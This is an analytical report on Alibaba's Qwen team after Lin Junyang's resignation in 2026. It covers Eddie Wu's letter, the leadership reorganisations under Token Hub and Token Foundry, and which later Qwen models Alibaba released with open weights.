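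LatePost published the commercial explanation before the meeting. Its report, which Geopolitechs reproduces above 36Kr's, said that Alibaba's commercial objectives and Qwen's technical goals were not fully aligned. It described influence among open-model developers as a means to Alibaba's real aims of selling cloud services and building a dominant AI app. The report counts the reactions to Lin's post as of 4 a.m., so its reporters appear to have written it about nine hours before Wu spoke to staff. This was their own analysis, which they couldn't have taken from the executives' remarks that afternoon.

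Outside its account of the meeting, 36Kr similarly linked the turmoil to rapid changes in Alibaba's AI strategy, which some employees felt had moved away from the model team's priorities. KrASIA's version adds that this was the employees' view and that Alibaba had not confirmed it. The Decoder's *Alibaba's chief AI developer quits, taking key team members with him* also drew on 36Kr but reports no admission.

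The strongest later evidence of a dispute is a Financial Times report that disagreements over strategy led senior figures to leave Qwen and that Zhou then took control. The newspaper cited two people with knowledge of the matter and a memo to staff. If the memo described the disagreements, it would be close to an official acknowledgement. But the sentence citing the memo also covers Zhou's position, and the memo may have supported only that part. The article quotes no executive conceding a mistake.

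On 5 March, Alibaba publicly denied that it had ever assessed the model team on commercial measures. It also told China Daily that the team remained stable and dismissed talk of a "collective resignation", as Li reported. Even if Alibaba was franker with its staff than with the newspaper, the people who described the meeting to 36Kr had passed on an apology for poor communication, and they would have had little reason to leave out a more damaging admission about strategy.

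## What did Eddie Wu's letter of 5 March decide and promise?

Wu wrote to the staff of Tongyi Lab on the morning of 5 March, less than a day after the emergency meeting. In the letter, he accepted Lin's resignation, confirmed Zhou Jingren as head of the lab and announced the Foundation Model Task Force. He also promised to keep the open-source strategy, spend more on AI research and try harder to recruit top researchers.

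Wu thanked Lin but didn't explain why he was leaving or name a successor. He also didn't mention the plan to split the Qwen team or repeat Jiang Fang's apology.

### The wording

The fullest English text of the letter is in an investor forum post, *What's my take on Lin Junyang's departure?*, by an anonymous Alibaba shareholder who presents it as the original. The English reads like machine translation, with "basic model" for "foundation model". The post would be weak evidence by itself, but its text agrees with what Reuters and China Daily reported about the letter.

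Other outlets quoted parts of the letter in smoother English. The Decoder quoted two sentences, which it took from the technology news site The Information. Dear Hueman, a newsletter that presents itself as the work of an AI, quotes several more phrases in *Alibaba's Qwen AI Chief Junyang Lin Resigns* (2026). It miscounts the words in Lin's seven-word post, so it isn't reliable on details, but its quotations follow the forum text closely.

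| Subject | Forum post | Another English version | Source of the other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task force's job | "mobilize group resources to support the construction of basic models" | "jointly coordinate group-wide resources to accelerate foundation model development" | Dear Hueman |
| Importance of the models | "our key strategy for the future" | "a core strategic priority for our future" | The Decoder |
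| Open models | "continuing to adhere to the open-source model strategy" | "continue to adhere to its open-source model strategy" | Lu |
| Research spending | "persistently increase R&D investment in the AI field" | "further scale up investment in AI research and development" | Dear Hueman |
| Hiring | "intensify efforts to attract outstanding talents" | "accelerate the recruitment of top talent" | Dear Hueman |

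The versions differ most on the task force's job. Pan and Chen use "accelerate", which implies that Alibaba would develop models faster. Li and the forum post use "support", which implies only help and is also the word in the group's Chinese name.

Wu addressed the letter to "Tongyi Lab colleagues", according to the forum text, so he was promising the group's resources to the people who would receive them. If other divisions had to give up chips or engineers, he would have needed to tell them separately, and no outlet has reported a similar letter to them.

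### Decisions that took effect at once

Wu's acceptance of the resignation ended any chance that Lin would stay.

The decision about Zhou changed nothing formally, because he already ran the lab. CnTechPost reported that he would "temporarily take over", but the forum text, Reuters and China Daily all say he would continue in the job, and none mentions a time limit. CnTechPost may have meant that Zhou would cover Lin's duties temporarily. That would make sense, since Wu had named nobody else to lead Qwen and Li reported that Zhou would take a leading role in developing the model. In practice, responsibility for Qwen moved up one level, to Zhou. His position changed in June, when Alibaba put its model business directly under Wu and made Zhou chief scientist, according to 凤凰网科技's *阿里巴巴成立Token Foundry事业部，由CEO吴泳铭负责* (2026).

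Wu named the task force's three coordinators, but the group itself was still a promise. He wrote that the company "will establish" it, and its usefulness depended on what the coordinators did afterwards.

### What was the task force?

The group's Chinese name, which DoNews printed in a headline that day, is 基础模型支持小组, literally "foundation model support group". Li and CnTechPost translate it that way, while Reuters and The Information call the same body a task force. It was a group of executives who would find resources for the people building the models, though "task force" can suggest a team that builds models itself.

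The third coordinator is Wu Zeming, whom Eddie Wu referred to in the letter by his company nickname, "Fan Yu". Li also uses the nickname, while Pan and Chen use his real name.

Each of them could contribute something different. Zhou knew the researchers' needs and the cloud business. Wu Zeming had worked at Taobao, so he was well placed to find engineers or machines in the e-commerce business. Eddie Wu could overrule both of them and the heads of other divisions.

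Suppose Qwen needed several thousand chips for a pre-training run and Alibaba Cloud wanted to rent the same chips to customers. Zhou could argue for the researchers, but giving them the chips would cost the cloud business revenue. Eddie Wu, as a member of the group, would hear the argument and could decide to accept that loss. The group's membership suggests it would work this way, but Alibaba did not publish a procedure.

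The group gave its members no obvious new powers. As chief executive, Wu could presumably have moved chips to Qwen the week before without it. A standing group could still give the lab a regular way to report shortages, and it would make it harder for Wu to say again that he should have known earlier. The Decoder reports that Wu would lead the group, but in the forum text all three coordinate it.

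None of the three coordinators worked on Qwen's models day to day. With Lin gone, the researchers depended on Zhou to speak for them. Some of them had challenged him over chips the previous afternoon. Jiang Fang, the chief people officer, wasn't a coordinator, although hiring was one of the letter's main promises. The group may have had other members whom Wu didn't name.

Alibaba did not publish a budget for the task force or say whether it would have its own staff, how many chips it could allocate or how often it would meet. It also set no public targets or end date, so outsiders had no agreed way to judge whether the task force had succeeded or even still existed. ITBear's *阿里AI布局再深化* (2026) reports that Wu set up a group technology committee on 8 April. It is unclear from the March letter whether he meant the task force to continue alongside it.

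### Promises that outsiders could check

Wu attached no number or date to any of his promises, so checking them means choosing a reasonable standard for each.

Wu's promise on open models is best judged against what Alibaba was doing when he wrote. It was publishing Qwen 3.5 models in sizes from very small to very large, while keeping some flagships closed. Wu promised to continue that strategy, not to open every model. Alibaba would keep the promise in full if later generations had a similar range of open models, including large ones, that businesses could still use freely. If it released only small models, it could still say it had an open-source strategy, but not the same one as in March. Delays would matter too, because an open model is much less useful if it appears a year after its closed equivalent.

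Wu promised to spend more on research and development. The best evidence that he kept this promise would be a rise in spending on model research that lasted more than one or two quarters, which is what "persistently" in the forum text seems to mean. Alibaba's total investment in AI is too broad a measure because it could include data centres built mainly to rent out, and its total spending on product development would include work on shopping and delivery software.

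Wu promised greater effort on hiring, which Alibaba could technically meet just by posting more job advertisements. A better test is whether the number of experienced researchers on the model teams grew, and whether the new hires stayed. Replacing Lin and Yu Bowen would only restore what Alibaba had before. Relaxing the hiring limits that employees had complained about would also have been good evidence that Wu meant it.

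If the insider who spoke to Li was right that recruiting senior researchers had led to the change in Lin's role, Wu was promising more of the policy that had helped cause the problem. The shareholder who posted the letter approved of the policy, arguing that Alibaba needed more "talent density" and was right not to sacrifice it for a few individuals.

The promise to mobilise group resources is the easiest to define. Alibaba would keep it by moving chips, engineers or money from other parts of the company to model development. Moving people between teams inside Tongyi Lab wouldn't count, because the lab already had them.

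### Did Wu promise more compute?

The forum text of the letter doesn't mention compute, chips or servers. The closest phrase is "group resources". Pan and Chen report a pledge of "additional resources", again without saying what kind.

Executives had been only slightly more specific at the meeting on 4 March, where Zhou mentioned a broader plan to deal with the shortage. No account describes any of them promising an amount of compute or a delivery date.

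*Alibaba Forms CEO-Led Task Force After Qwen Leader Exits*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle, explicitly mentions plans to "expand computing capacity", which it attributes to company communications. Its overview doesn't identify those communications, and it may have combined the letter with reports of the meeting.

Staff could reasonably have taken "resources" to include chips, and Wu may well have had them in mind. But he left himself free to provide engineers or money instead. Even the promise reported by Particle would not have guaranteed Qwen anything, because Alibaba could add chips and rent all of the new ones to customers. The researchers needed a larger or more dependable share of Alibaba's computing capacity for training and experiments.

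### What Alibaba denied the same day

Alibaba also responded publicly on Thursday to rumours that Qwen's core team had resigned together and that the company was scaling back open releases. Cheng reports that Alibaba said the team was stable, there had been no mass resignation and all of Qwen's products and services were working normally. Yicai Global (2026) adds that Alibaba used the same statement to invite leading AI researchers from around the world to join. In a separate reply to China Daily, the company denied judging the model team on commercial measures.

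The denial of a mass resignation is probably accurate. Reports had named only four people who left, including Hui Binyuan in January. Even if the younger researchers whom 36Kr mentioned brought the total to ten, about nine-tenths of the core team would have remained. Dear Hueman called the exits "a coordinated departure", but its only evidence is that they happened at about the same time, which could also be because people were reacting to the same news.

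The company's claim that the team was stable is harder to accept. In a little over two months, Qwen had lost its technical lead and the heads of post-training and programming models. Lin had taken over the programming work from Hui, so his exit left it without a leader for the second time since January. Zhou Hao, who was due to take over post-training, was new to the lab. The company gave no resignation figures, which would have been the simplest support for its claim.

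The assurance about products was little help in judging the state of the research team, because a finished model can keep answering requests after the researchers who trained it have left. If their departure did harm Qwen, the harm would appear later as delayed or weaker models.

Alibaba told Cheng that "Qwen will continue to adhere to its open-source strategy", almost the same words Wu used to staff. Cheng also writes that the company denied it was scaling the strategy back. That is a slightly stronger commitment than the letter's, because a company could keep the strategy while releasing fewer models under it. However, the denial is in Cheng's paraphrase, and it covers only what Alibaba was doing at the time.

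CnTechPost reported the same day that Alibaba was trying to assess how free models affected its sales of paid API access. Both this report and Alibaba's denial could be true if the company had not yet decided to change anything.

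## What became of the task force and of Zhou Jingren's command?

No outlet appears to have reported any meeting or decision by the Foundation Model Task Force after Wu announced it on 5 March. Alibaba later created other bodies, each headed by Wu, and by June he was running the model business himself. Over the same three months, Zhou Jingren, whom the March letter had confirmed as head of Tongyi Lab, received grander titles but lost control of Qwen.

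| Date (2026) | Change | Zhou Jingren's position afterwards | Head of Qwen's language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March | Wu announces the task force | Head of Tongyi Lab, chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud | Zhou, temporarily |
| 16 March | Alibaba Token Hub, under Wu, takes in Tongyi Lab | Same posts | Zhou, temporarily |
| 8 April | Wu sets up a technology committee, and Tongyi Lab becomes a business unit | Head of the Tongyi unit, chief AI architect | Zhou, temporarily |
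| 8 June | Token Foundry, under Wu, takes in the Tongyi unit | Chief scientist, head of a new research institute | Nobody named publicly |
| 21 September | A conference programme lists Liu Dayiheng's new post | Unchanged | Liu Dayiheng |

### 16 March: Alibaba Token Hub

Eleven days after his letter, Wu took charge of a new business group called Alibaba Token Hub (ATH). A token is a small unit of text or other data that a model processes, and companies usually charge for model use by the token. *Alibaba CEO takes helm of new AI-focused business group* (Hall, 2026) lists ATH's five units as Tongyi Laboratory, the MaaS business line, Qwen, Wukong and AI Innovation. MaaS, or model-as-a-service, means selling customers access to models. The Qwen unit is the division behind the consumer app, while the researchers who train Qwen's models joined ATH as part of Tongyi Laboratory. Wukong builds AI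 workplace software for companies, and AI Innovation tries out new products in small teams.

Alibaba said the group would be a core business alongside e-commerce and cloud services, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba Tightens AI Organization Further by Setting Up Token Foundry Unit*. Alibaba had formed the lab inside the cloud division in 2022. The researchers now belonged to a group equal in rank to that division, which rented out the chips they wanted.

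The chain of command for Qwen's researchers hardly changed that day, as Zhou still ran the lab under Wu. But Wu gained direct control of the units that would sell the lab's models or build products on them. In his memo to staff, he described "a mandate to drive strategic coordination across our AI businesses". Zhou became one of several unit heads under Wu, who as chief executive now had a formal reason to involve himself in the lab's work.

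Hall notes that the change followed questions about Alibaba's AI strategy after Lin's exit. Alibaba was probably already planning the business group when Wu wrote to the lab, since eleven days is a short time to design one. If so, Wu announced a task force to coordinate resources while preparing a much larger structure that could do the same.

### 8 April: a committee with the same three members

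On 8 April Wu announced a group technology committee. CnTechPost's *Alibaba restructures AI leadership, upgrades Tongyi Lab to business unit* (2026) names Wu as its leader and Zhou Jingren, Wu Zeming and Li Feifei as core members. Wu, Zhou and Wu Zeming were the task force's coordinators. Li, a database specialist who shares a name with the Stanford computer-vision researcher, had just replaced Zhou as chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud. In March Zhou had represented both the lab and the cloud business on the task force, and on the committee he and Li split those roles.

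This makes the committee the task force's most likely successor, although Alibaba has not said so. Pan and Chen reported that the task force existed to find resources for foundation models. The committee's members also looked after cloud infrastructure and the group's other AI platforms, but they could do everything Wu had asked of the task force. It is also possible that the task force simply lapsed, since Wu could move staff or money between the Token Hub units on his own authority.

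An AI-generated timeline attached to Caixin's *Alibaba Consolidates AI Efforts Into New Token Hub Unit* (2026) may contain a later trace of the task force. It lists the planned "foundational model support group" under 16 March, together with the confirmation that Zhou would keep Tongyi Lab. Both decisions come from the letter of 5 March, so the timeline has probably misdated them. If the date is right, Alibaba was still only planning the group eleven days after Wu announced it.

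The task force had just under five weeks before the committee appeared. Nobody has reported that it settled any urgent requests for chips or engineers in that time, though its executives could have met and done so privately.

The April memo also turned Tongyi Lab into the Tongyi large model business unit, put Zhou in charge of it, and made him the committee's chief AI architect. In exchange, he gave up his post at Alibaba Cloud. Southern Metropolis Daily's *阿里巴巴首席科学家周靖人离职？* (2026) confirms that he left the post. He lost authority over the cloud's technology five weeks after employees asked him why customers could get chips more easily than they could. Zhou now had to request infrastructure from Li, who oversaw it.

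The change halved Zhou's territory, as the pseudonymous columnist AI唱反调 (2026) wrote in *周靖人没走，但阿里AI的决策层正在慢性消耗*, but his workload is an ordinary explanation. After Lin left, Zhou was running the lab, overseeing technology for one of the world's largest cloud businesses and standing in as head of Qwen, a job that a DoNews column compared to firefighting. Someone with three such jobs might reasonably drop one. Zhou kept Qwen, and in April he still had the whole model business and a seat on the committee above it.

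### 8 June: Wu takes over the model business

Two months later Alibaba merged Zhou's unit with Future Life Lab to form Token Foundry and put Wu directly in charge. Future Life Lab came from the shopping business Taobao and Tmall Group. According to *Alibaba forges Token Foundry as it hammers AI ambitions into shape* (Chen, 2026), the lab had developed Happy Horse, which generates video, and Happy Oyster, an "open-world" model. Zheng Bo, the shopping group's chief scientist, oversaw the lab. Zhang Di, who had led the video model Kling at the rival company Kuaishou, ran it under him.

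Token Foundry is part of Token Hub. Wu therefore held three consecutive levels of management above Qwen's researchers, as chief executive of Alibaba, head of Token Hub and head of Token Foundry. In early March Lin had answered to Zhou, and Zhou to Wu. Wallstreetcn's *阿里成立“词元工厂” 加快“造铲”力度* (2026) reports that the Tongyi unit continued to exist inside Token Foundry, but doesn't name a new head for the unit.

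Zhou became Alibaba's chief scientist and the founding head of an AI Future Research Institute. 凤凰网科技 called chief scientist the highest academic title in Alibaba's technical system and described the appointment as recognition of his contribution and a strategic move for the future. Southern Metropolis Daily attributed nearly the same words to an unnamed insider, as did 字母榜's *成立Token Foundry事业部，阿里大模型加速冲刺SOTA* (2026). The similar wording suggests that all three outlets got it from a company briefing.

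As chief scientist, Zhou no longer ran the teams that trained Qwen or the video model Wan. The reports don't give the institute's staff numbers, budget or chip allocation, or mention whether any Qwen researchers moved there with him. AI唱反调 wondered whom a chief scientist would report to. Zhou presumably reported to Wu, since Wallstreetcn lists the institute as one of Token Hub's six parts.

Zhou's description of his work is consistent with a move away from daily management. In the biography printed with *Efficient and Reliable Systems for Building Foundation Models at Scale*, his abstract for a database conference, Zhou (2026) calls himself chief scientist and senior vice president and describes his leadership of Qwen and Wan in the past tense. The talk covered the systems that train and run foundation models, including continuing research. He was still working on problems that mattered to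 Qwen, but this gave him no obvious authority over its next model.

Zheng fared better in the merger. His laboratory moved from the shopping group into Token Foundry, which the chief executive ran personally, and his Happy Horse and Happy Oyster projects joined Qwen there.

### The report that Zhou had resigned

Within days of the announcement, people were claiming that Zhou had resigned. The technology outlet Bianews received tip-offs from 9 June but doubted them, because Alibaba had just given him the new title. Posts repeating the claim spread online from about 11 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to Bianews's *网传阿里首席科学家周靖人将离职* (2026). The next morning DoNews repeated a report from the outlet 智能纪元AGI that Zhou had submitted his resignation and that Alibaba was processing it.

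Bianews was still unsure of the claim when it published it. One reason it gave for taking the claim seriously was that on 11 June, the same week, Alibaba had replaced Chen Hang, the head of its workplace app DingTalk, after a former product manager published a 75,000-character account of how Chen ran it. The replacement showed that Alibaba was willing to change senior managers quickly, but it was not evidence of what Zhou intended to do.

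On Sunday 14 June, Alibaba told Southern Metropolis Daily that the resignation was purely a rumour and that people had been organising to spread it online. AI唱反调 thought the company's two days of silence meant it had been negotiating with Zhou. But the posts had begun late on Friday night and Alibaba answered on Sunday afternoon, so the weekend could just as easily explain the delay.

Later events support the denial. On 10 September Zhou spoke at a conference in Shanghai as Alibaba's chief scientist, on a panel with the chief executive of its affiliate Ant Group, according to a column by TrueView on DoNews. He hadn't left that summer. He might still have offered to resign and changed his mind, but none of the reports cites a document or a named witness for that.

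### Liu Dayiheng gets Lin's old job

After Lin left, Liu Dayiheng took charge of post-training and the programming models and Zhou became head of Qwen, both temporarily at first, according to a LatePost report that DoNews cites. When Zhou moved to his institute in June, Alibaba didn't publicly name a replacement.

The gap lasted until 21 September, when reporters noticed that the programme for Apsara, Alibaba Cloud's annual technology conference, listed Liu as head of the Qwen large language model project at Token Foundry. Two employees confirmed the appointment to The Information, in *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team*, and said it clarified the team's leadership after several reorganisations. By then Qwen had gone six and a half months without a permanent, publicly named leader. The uncertainty may have been smaller in practice, since AI唱反调 had already described Liu in June as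 Wu's real deputy for models.

Liu came from within the Qwen team. He finished a doctorate in computer science at Sichuan University in 2020, joined Alibaba the next year, and is an author of technical reports from the first Qwen to Qwen3-Omni and Qwen-Image. On 4 March, when some researchers feared that Alibaba would put an outsider in charge of them, he had put his colleagues' questions to Wu. By the time he took over, other people had already settled the team's budget and structure.

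At Apsara, Liu gave a talk on Qwen and agents. The year before, Zhou had presented seven new models in a 50-minute session. In 2026 four people shared that presentation, and TrueView could not find Zhou in the conference's list of speakers and guests. His absence can be explained without a dispute, because presenting the models was no longer his job.

TrueView describes a further regrouping by August. It says Alibaba combined its cloud business with its chip designer, T-Head, and its model laboratory with the Qwen app and office products, and that both groups reported to Wu. The column cites no announcement and doesn't say whether the regrouping changed anything for Qwen's researchers. It may be describing the categories in Alibaba's financial accounts rather than a new chain of command.

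### Zhou Hao and the threat to sue

Zhou Hao's position also became clearer on 27 November, when the Qwen team denied another rumour, an online article's claim that he had left. The team said the claim was made up and that it would sue. TechNode's *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief's departure, plans lawsuit over rumor* (2026) identifies the publisher as an account called "Top Huaren Kechuang She".

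The denial confirmed that Zhou Hao was head of post-training, a role still under discussion in March. He must have taken over at some point from Liu, who had been filling in. He originally reported to Zhou Jingren, who left the model business in June. He may now report to Liu, but no outlet has said so. TechNode adds that he had worked at Meta as well as Google DeepMind, and that the technical report for Google's Gemini 1.0 lists him as a co-lead of work on factual accuracy.

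Qwen stressed that the article had misspelled Zhou Hao's name, writing 周浩 instead of the identically pronounced 周昊, according to the statement in 东方财富网's *阿里千问辟谣Qwen后训练负责人离职* (2026). The misspelling is weak evidence that the story was invented, because AI唱反调 had made the same mistake in June while writing about his real job. Qwen's flat denial is stronger evidence. If Zhou Hao had left, he would probably have appeared at another company before long, revealing that Alibaba had threatened a publisher over a true story.

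In June Alibaba only asked people not to spread the rumour about Zhou Jingren. By November it was threatening legal action over false claims about the Qwen team in general. Alibaba has a right to object to invented resignations, but the threat may also make employees and small publishers more cautious about accurate leaks, which supplied most of what outsiders learned in March.

No further change in Qwen's leadership seems to have come to light by 5 December.

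### Coordination or a concentration of power?

Some of Alibaba's AI work clearly needed coordinating. In April, the Tongyi unit released a video-generation model, Wan2.7, and Future Life Lab released another, Happy Horse. DIGITIMES Asia's *Alibaba puts CEO directly in charge of new unit as AI* suggests that merging the teams could help Alibaba coordinate their staff, computing resources and plans, though the company hadn't publicly given that as its reason. Avoiding duplicated work had been an argument for splitting Qwen's team. The columnist 超聚焦 (2026) applies that argument to the whole company in *高管花式退场，阿里AI不需要“一号位”*, and adds that divisions with separate models can't share data.

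Wallstreetcn offers a reason for Wu, the chief executive, to take charge personally. Token Foundry depends on the cloud business, the chip designers and the sales teams, who would resist requests for help from a vice-president but not from him. An earlier chief executive, Daniel Zhang, had similarly taken direct control of Alibaba's cloud computing business.

Wallstreetcn lists six parts of Token Hub, and none of them is the cloud's infrastructure, which Li Feifei had been overseeing since April. 字母榜 therefore exaggerates in saying that models, infrastructure and products now belong to a single unit. If anything, this separation strengthens the case for Wu's involvement, since he alone has authority over both the models and the cloud.

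None of this explains why Zhou had to give up Qwen. Alibaba could have moved Future Life Lab into his business unit and left him reporting to Wu. The two video teams would still have had one manager, and Wu could still have overruled the cloud business on their behalf. A column republished by Sina, *阿里AI大集权，为什么是吴泳铭？* (2026), points out that Tencent and ByteDance had delegated AI to Yao Shunyu and Wu Yonghui respectively, while Alibaba's chief executive took charge of it himself.

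Alibaba has praised Zhou but given no reason for the change. He may have wanted to return to research. Wu may also have wanted closer control for commercial reasons, since Wallstreetcn reports that the company aimed to increase its token revenue to 30 times the early-April level by the end of the year. Nobody with direct knowledge has confirmed either explanation.

Bianews reported that people in the industry saw Zhou's new title as a promotion in name only, and the changes to his posts support that view. He lost responsibility for the cloud's technology in April and for the models in June. Some of the critics' other arguments are weaker. AI唱反调 treats the task force as the first reduction in Zhou's authority, but the March letter left him in charge of the lab and gave him a regular way to ask for other divisions' resources. The column also calls him the only technologist among business-minded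 decision-makers, but one of those it counts as business-minded, Wu Zeming, is the group's chief technology officer. Its claim that Zhou lost all power over budgets is plausible, but it cites no source.

The evidence that this weakened Qwen's technical leadership is mixed. Lin and Yu Bowen left before any of the reorganisations took effect. Zhou Jingren and Zhou Hao were later reported to have left too, but Zhou Jingren did not, and Zhou Hao almost certainly didn't either. The researchers did lose a senior advocate in Zhou Jingren, who had worked on the company's infrastructure for years and had been an Alibaba partner, a member of its top decision-making body, since December 2025. Liu has spent his career at Alibaba as a researcher, but he may have more direct access to Wu than Lin ever had.

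TrueView suggests that Alibaba wanted to stop depending on one star. In that reading, Wu handles resources, Zhou long-term research and Liu the daily work on models, so another resignation would do less damage. That would be a sensible response to Lin's exit, but the arrangement also makes Qwen depend more on Wu, who also runs an e-commerce company and has no publicly named deputy at Token Foundry. If the researchers run short of chips again, he would have little basis for blaming an intermediate manager for not telling him.

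## Did Alibaba go on releasing open models?

Alibaba went on publishing open Qwen models after Lin left, as Eddie Wu had promised in his letter. But it released them in fewer sizes and kept most of its strongest new models closed. The main exception came in August, when Alibaba opened a top-of-the-range Qwen model for the first time, but it kept the next one closed three months later.

### What was closed in Lin's time

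Alibaba already had closed models before Lin resigned. It started its Max line, the most capable Qwen models, in January 2025. Until August 2026, customers could use them only through Alibaba's API and chat app, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from the online-education company DeepLearning.AI. Lin led the development of one of these models, Qwen3-Max. The Decoder noted that many other Qwen models weren't open source either.

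For part of 2025, though, Alibaba's open models were close to its best. When Qwen3 came out that April, Pandaily called an open model with 235 billion parameters the flagship. Qwen3-Max, which has over a trillion parameters, overtook it later that year. This is probably why *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, from the same publisher, describes top-tier Qwen models as closed since late 2025 rather than since January.

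Under Lin, the team released a wide range of open models, some of them very large, but Alibaba usually reserved its most capable models for paying customers. What Alibaba did next should be judged against that record.

### The releases of 2026

On the code-sharing site GitHub, Qwen lists its open releases up to 14 August. The table adds later models and closed ones from press reports. The dates 30 March and 2 April come from an AI-generated digest of Caixin's *In Depth* (2026). A dash means neither Qwen's list nor the reports give the detail.

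| Date (2026) | Model | Parameters (active) | Weights | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 February | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion (17 billion) | Open | Apache 2.0 |
| 24 February | Three mid-sized Qwen 3.5 models | 122 billion (10 billion), 35 billion (3 billion), 27 billion | Open | Apache 2.0 |
| 2 March | Four small Qwen 3.5 models | 9, 4, 2 and 0.8 billion | Open | Apache 2.0 |
| 30 March | Qwen 3.5-Omni | – | None listed | – |
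| 2 April | Qwen 3.6-Plus | – | None listed | – |
| 16 April | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion (3 billion) | Open | Apache 2.0 |
| 22 April | Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | Open | Apache 2.0 |
| About June | Qwen3.7-Max | – | Closed | – |
| 12 August | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 2.4 trillion (95 billion) | Open | Custom |
| 14 August | Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | Open | Apache 2.0 |
| 26 August | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125 billion (6 billion) | Open | – |
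| 16 November | Qwen4-Max | 2.4 trillion (71 billion) | Closed | – |
| 4 December | Qwen4-35B-A3B | 35 billion (3 billion) | Open | Apache 2.0 |

Models with an "active" figure use only some of their parameters for each token. Each reply therefore takes less computation, but the computer still has to store all the parameters.

The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute a model, including commercially. According to a copy of Qwen's April notes on the website OproAI, the licence covered all the team's open-weight models. NVIDIA's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B* also lists it for that model. By August, Qwen had replaced the general statement in its notes with an instruction to check each model's licence file.

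Alibaba released eight open models in this main series in the two weeks before Lin resigned, and six in the nine months afterwards. All six have at least 27 billion parameters, so the series has no successors to the phone-sized models that the team released the evening before Lin resigned. People building for phones can still download those older models, but they have missed three generations of improvements.

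The count leaves out image, speech and other specialised models. Alibaba's own total of open Qwen models rose from more than 400 in the spring to more than 460 in August, so the company evidently released many that aren't in the table.

### The closed spring

The Financial Times reported that Alibaba was shifting its strategy towards models it could charge for, and had released several closed models in April as part of that shift. Its leading models were available only through its cloud business.

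Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist writing in the Taipei Times, counted three proprietary models by then. She doesn't name them, but the dates in Caixin's digest suggest they were Qwen 3.5-Omni, the image generator Wan 2.7-Image and Qwen 3.6-Plus. If so, Omni was a clear change of practice, because Alibaba had published the weights of the previous version, Qwen3-Omni. Qwen 3.6-Plus is harder to judge, since Alibaba had long sold some of its better models only as a service.

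A person familiar with Alibaba's strategy told the Financial Times that the company would continue to release advanced open-source models "in some areas". The same person said Alibaba was behind Happy Horse, an open-source video generator that had appeared anonymously that week. By 22 April the Qwen team had also released two open Qwen 3.6 models. The prediction was correct, although almost any open release would have fulfilled it.

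Qwen 3.7 was a bigger departure, because Qwen's list shows no open weights for that generation in any size. *Is Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max China's next top AI model?* (Nusca, 2026) reports that Alibaba launched it about two months before Qwen 3.8. From Wu's letter in March until 12 August, the largest new open model in the main series had 35 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as the one Alibaba had opened in February. If Wu's promise meant continuing the practice of early March, including large open models, Alibaba didn't keep it during those five months.

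### A flagship with conditions

Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max as a paid service on 2 August and published its weights ten days later. Qwen described it as the first Max-class model the team had opened. It had six times as many parameters as the largest Qwen 3.5 model, so measured by the size of its open models, Alibaba was more open than it had been under Lin.

Competition probably had more to do with this than the March letter. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes how other Chinese companies took turns leading in open models while Alibaba kept its best models closed. In July Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the largest and best-performing open model at the time. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max at a Shanghai conference days after Moonshot made K3 available.

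The free version of Qwen3.8-Max does less than the paid one. According to Qwen, the free version accepts only text and has to reason before every answer, while paying customers can also submit images, turn the reasoning off and use built-in tools. The paid version handles a million tokens of context (the material a model can consider at once) by default, compared with about 262,000 for the free version, though users can extend the free version's limit to roughly a million.

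Qwen3.8-Max's licence also has conditions that Apache 2.0 doesn't. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must credit the model. A company that uses it to sell model access or a coding assistant needs a separate licence if it earns more than $50 million a year from those sales. Most businesses would never reach these limits, but a large cloud company selling the model in competition with Alibaba might well do so.

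Few organisations can run the model themselves anyway. The 397-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 takes up 807 gigabytes, so a model with 2.4 trillion parameters would need nearly five terabytes at the same precision.

For most developers, Qwen3.8-27B was probably the more useful release. It came out two days later with its full capabilities and an Apache 2.0 licence. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* cites Alibaba as saying that the model can run on consumer hardware, and even on a laptop if compressed. DeepLearning.AI reports that it scored 52 on Artificial Analysis's index of model ability, below Qwen3.8-Max at 58 but above Qwen3.7-Max, the closed flagship Alibaba was charging for two months earlier, at 47.

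Alibaba released a third open Qwen 3.8 model on 26 August. Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Releases Smaller, Cost-Effective Qwen AI Model* (2026), a Bloomberg report, calls it Qwen3.8-Flash, while Willison calls the open version Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The model used the design Alibaba had developed for Qwen4, so outside developers could try that design almost three months before the first Qwen4 model went on sale.

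### Qwen4-Max goes back behind the API

On 16 November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without publishing its weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships. However, Qwen3.8-Max was the only earlier Max model with open weights, so Alibaba was returning to its usual practice for Max models.

The launch announcement doesn't mention releasing Qwen4-Max as an open model later, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR. The announcement promises smaller open models from the same generation, without giving sizes or dates. The post reports that there were no Qwen4 weights on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, the day after the announcement.

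Alibaba kept that promise quickly. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reported the first open Qwen4 model on 4 December, 18 days after the Max launch. The model has an Apache 2.0 licence and, unlike the open version of Qwen3.8-Max, accepts images and video as well as text and handles over a million tokens without being extended. But it has about one-seventieth as many parameters as the flagship, and no outlet had reported a larger open Qwen4 model by 5 December.

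Reports of the launch don't give Alibaba's reason for keeping Qwen4-Max's weights closed. The company was trying to increase paid use at the time, and it priced input at $1.50 per million tokens, a quarter less than for Qwen3.8-Max. If it had published the weights, other companies could have hosted the model and charged even less.

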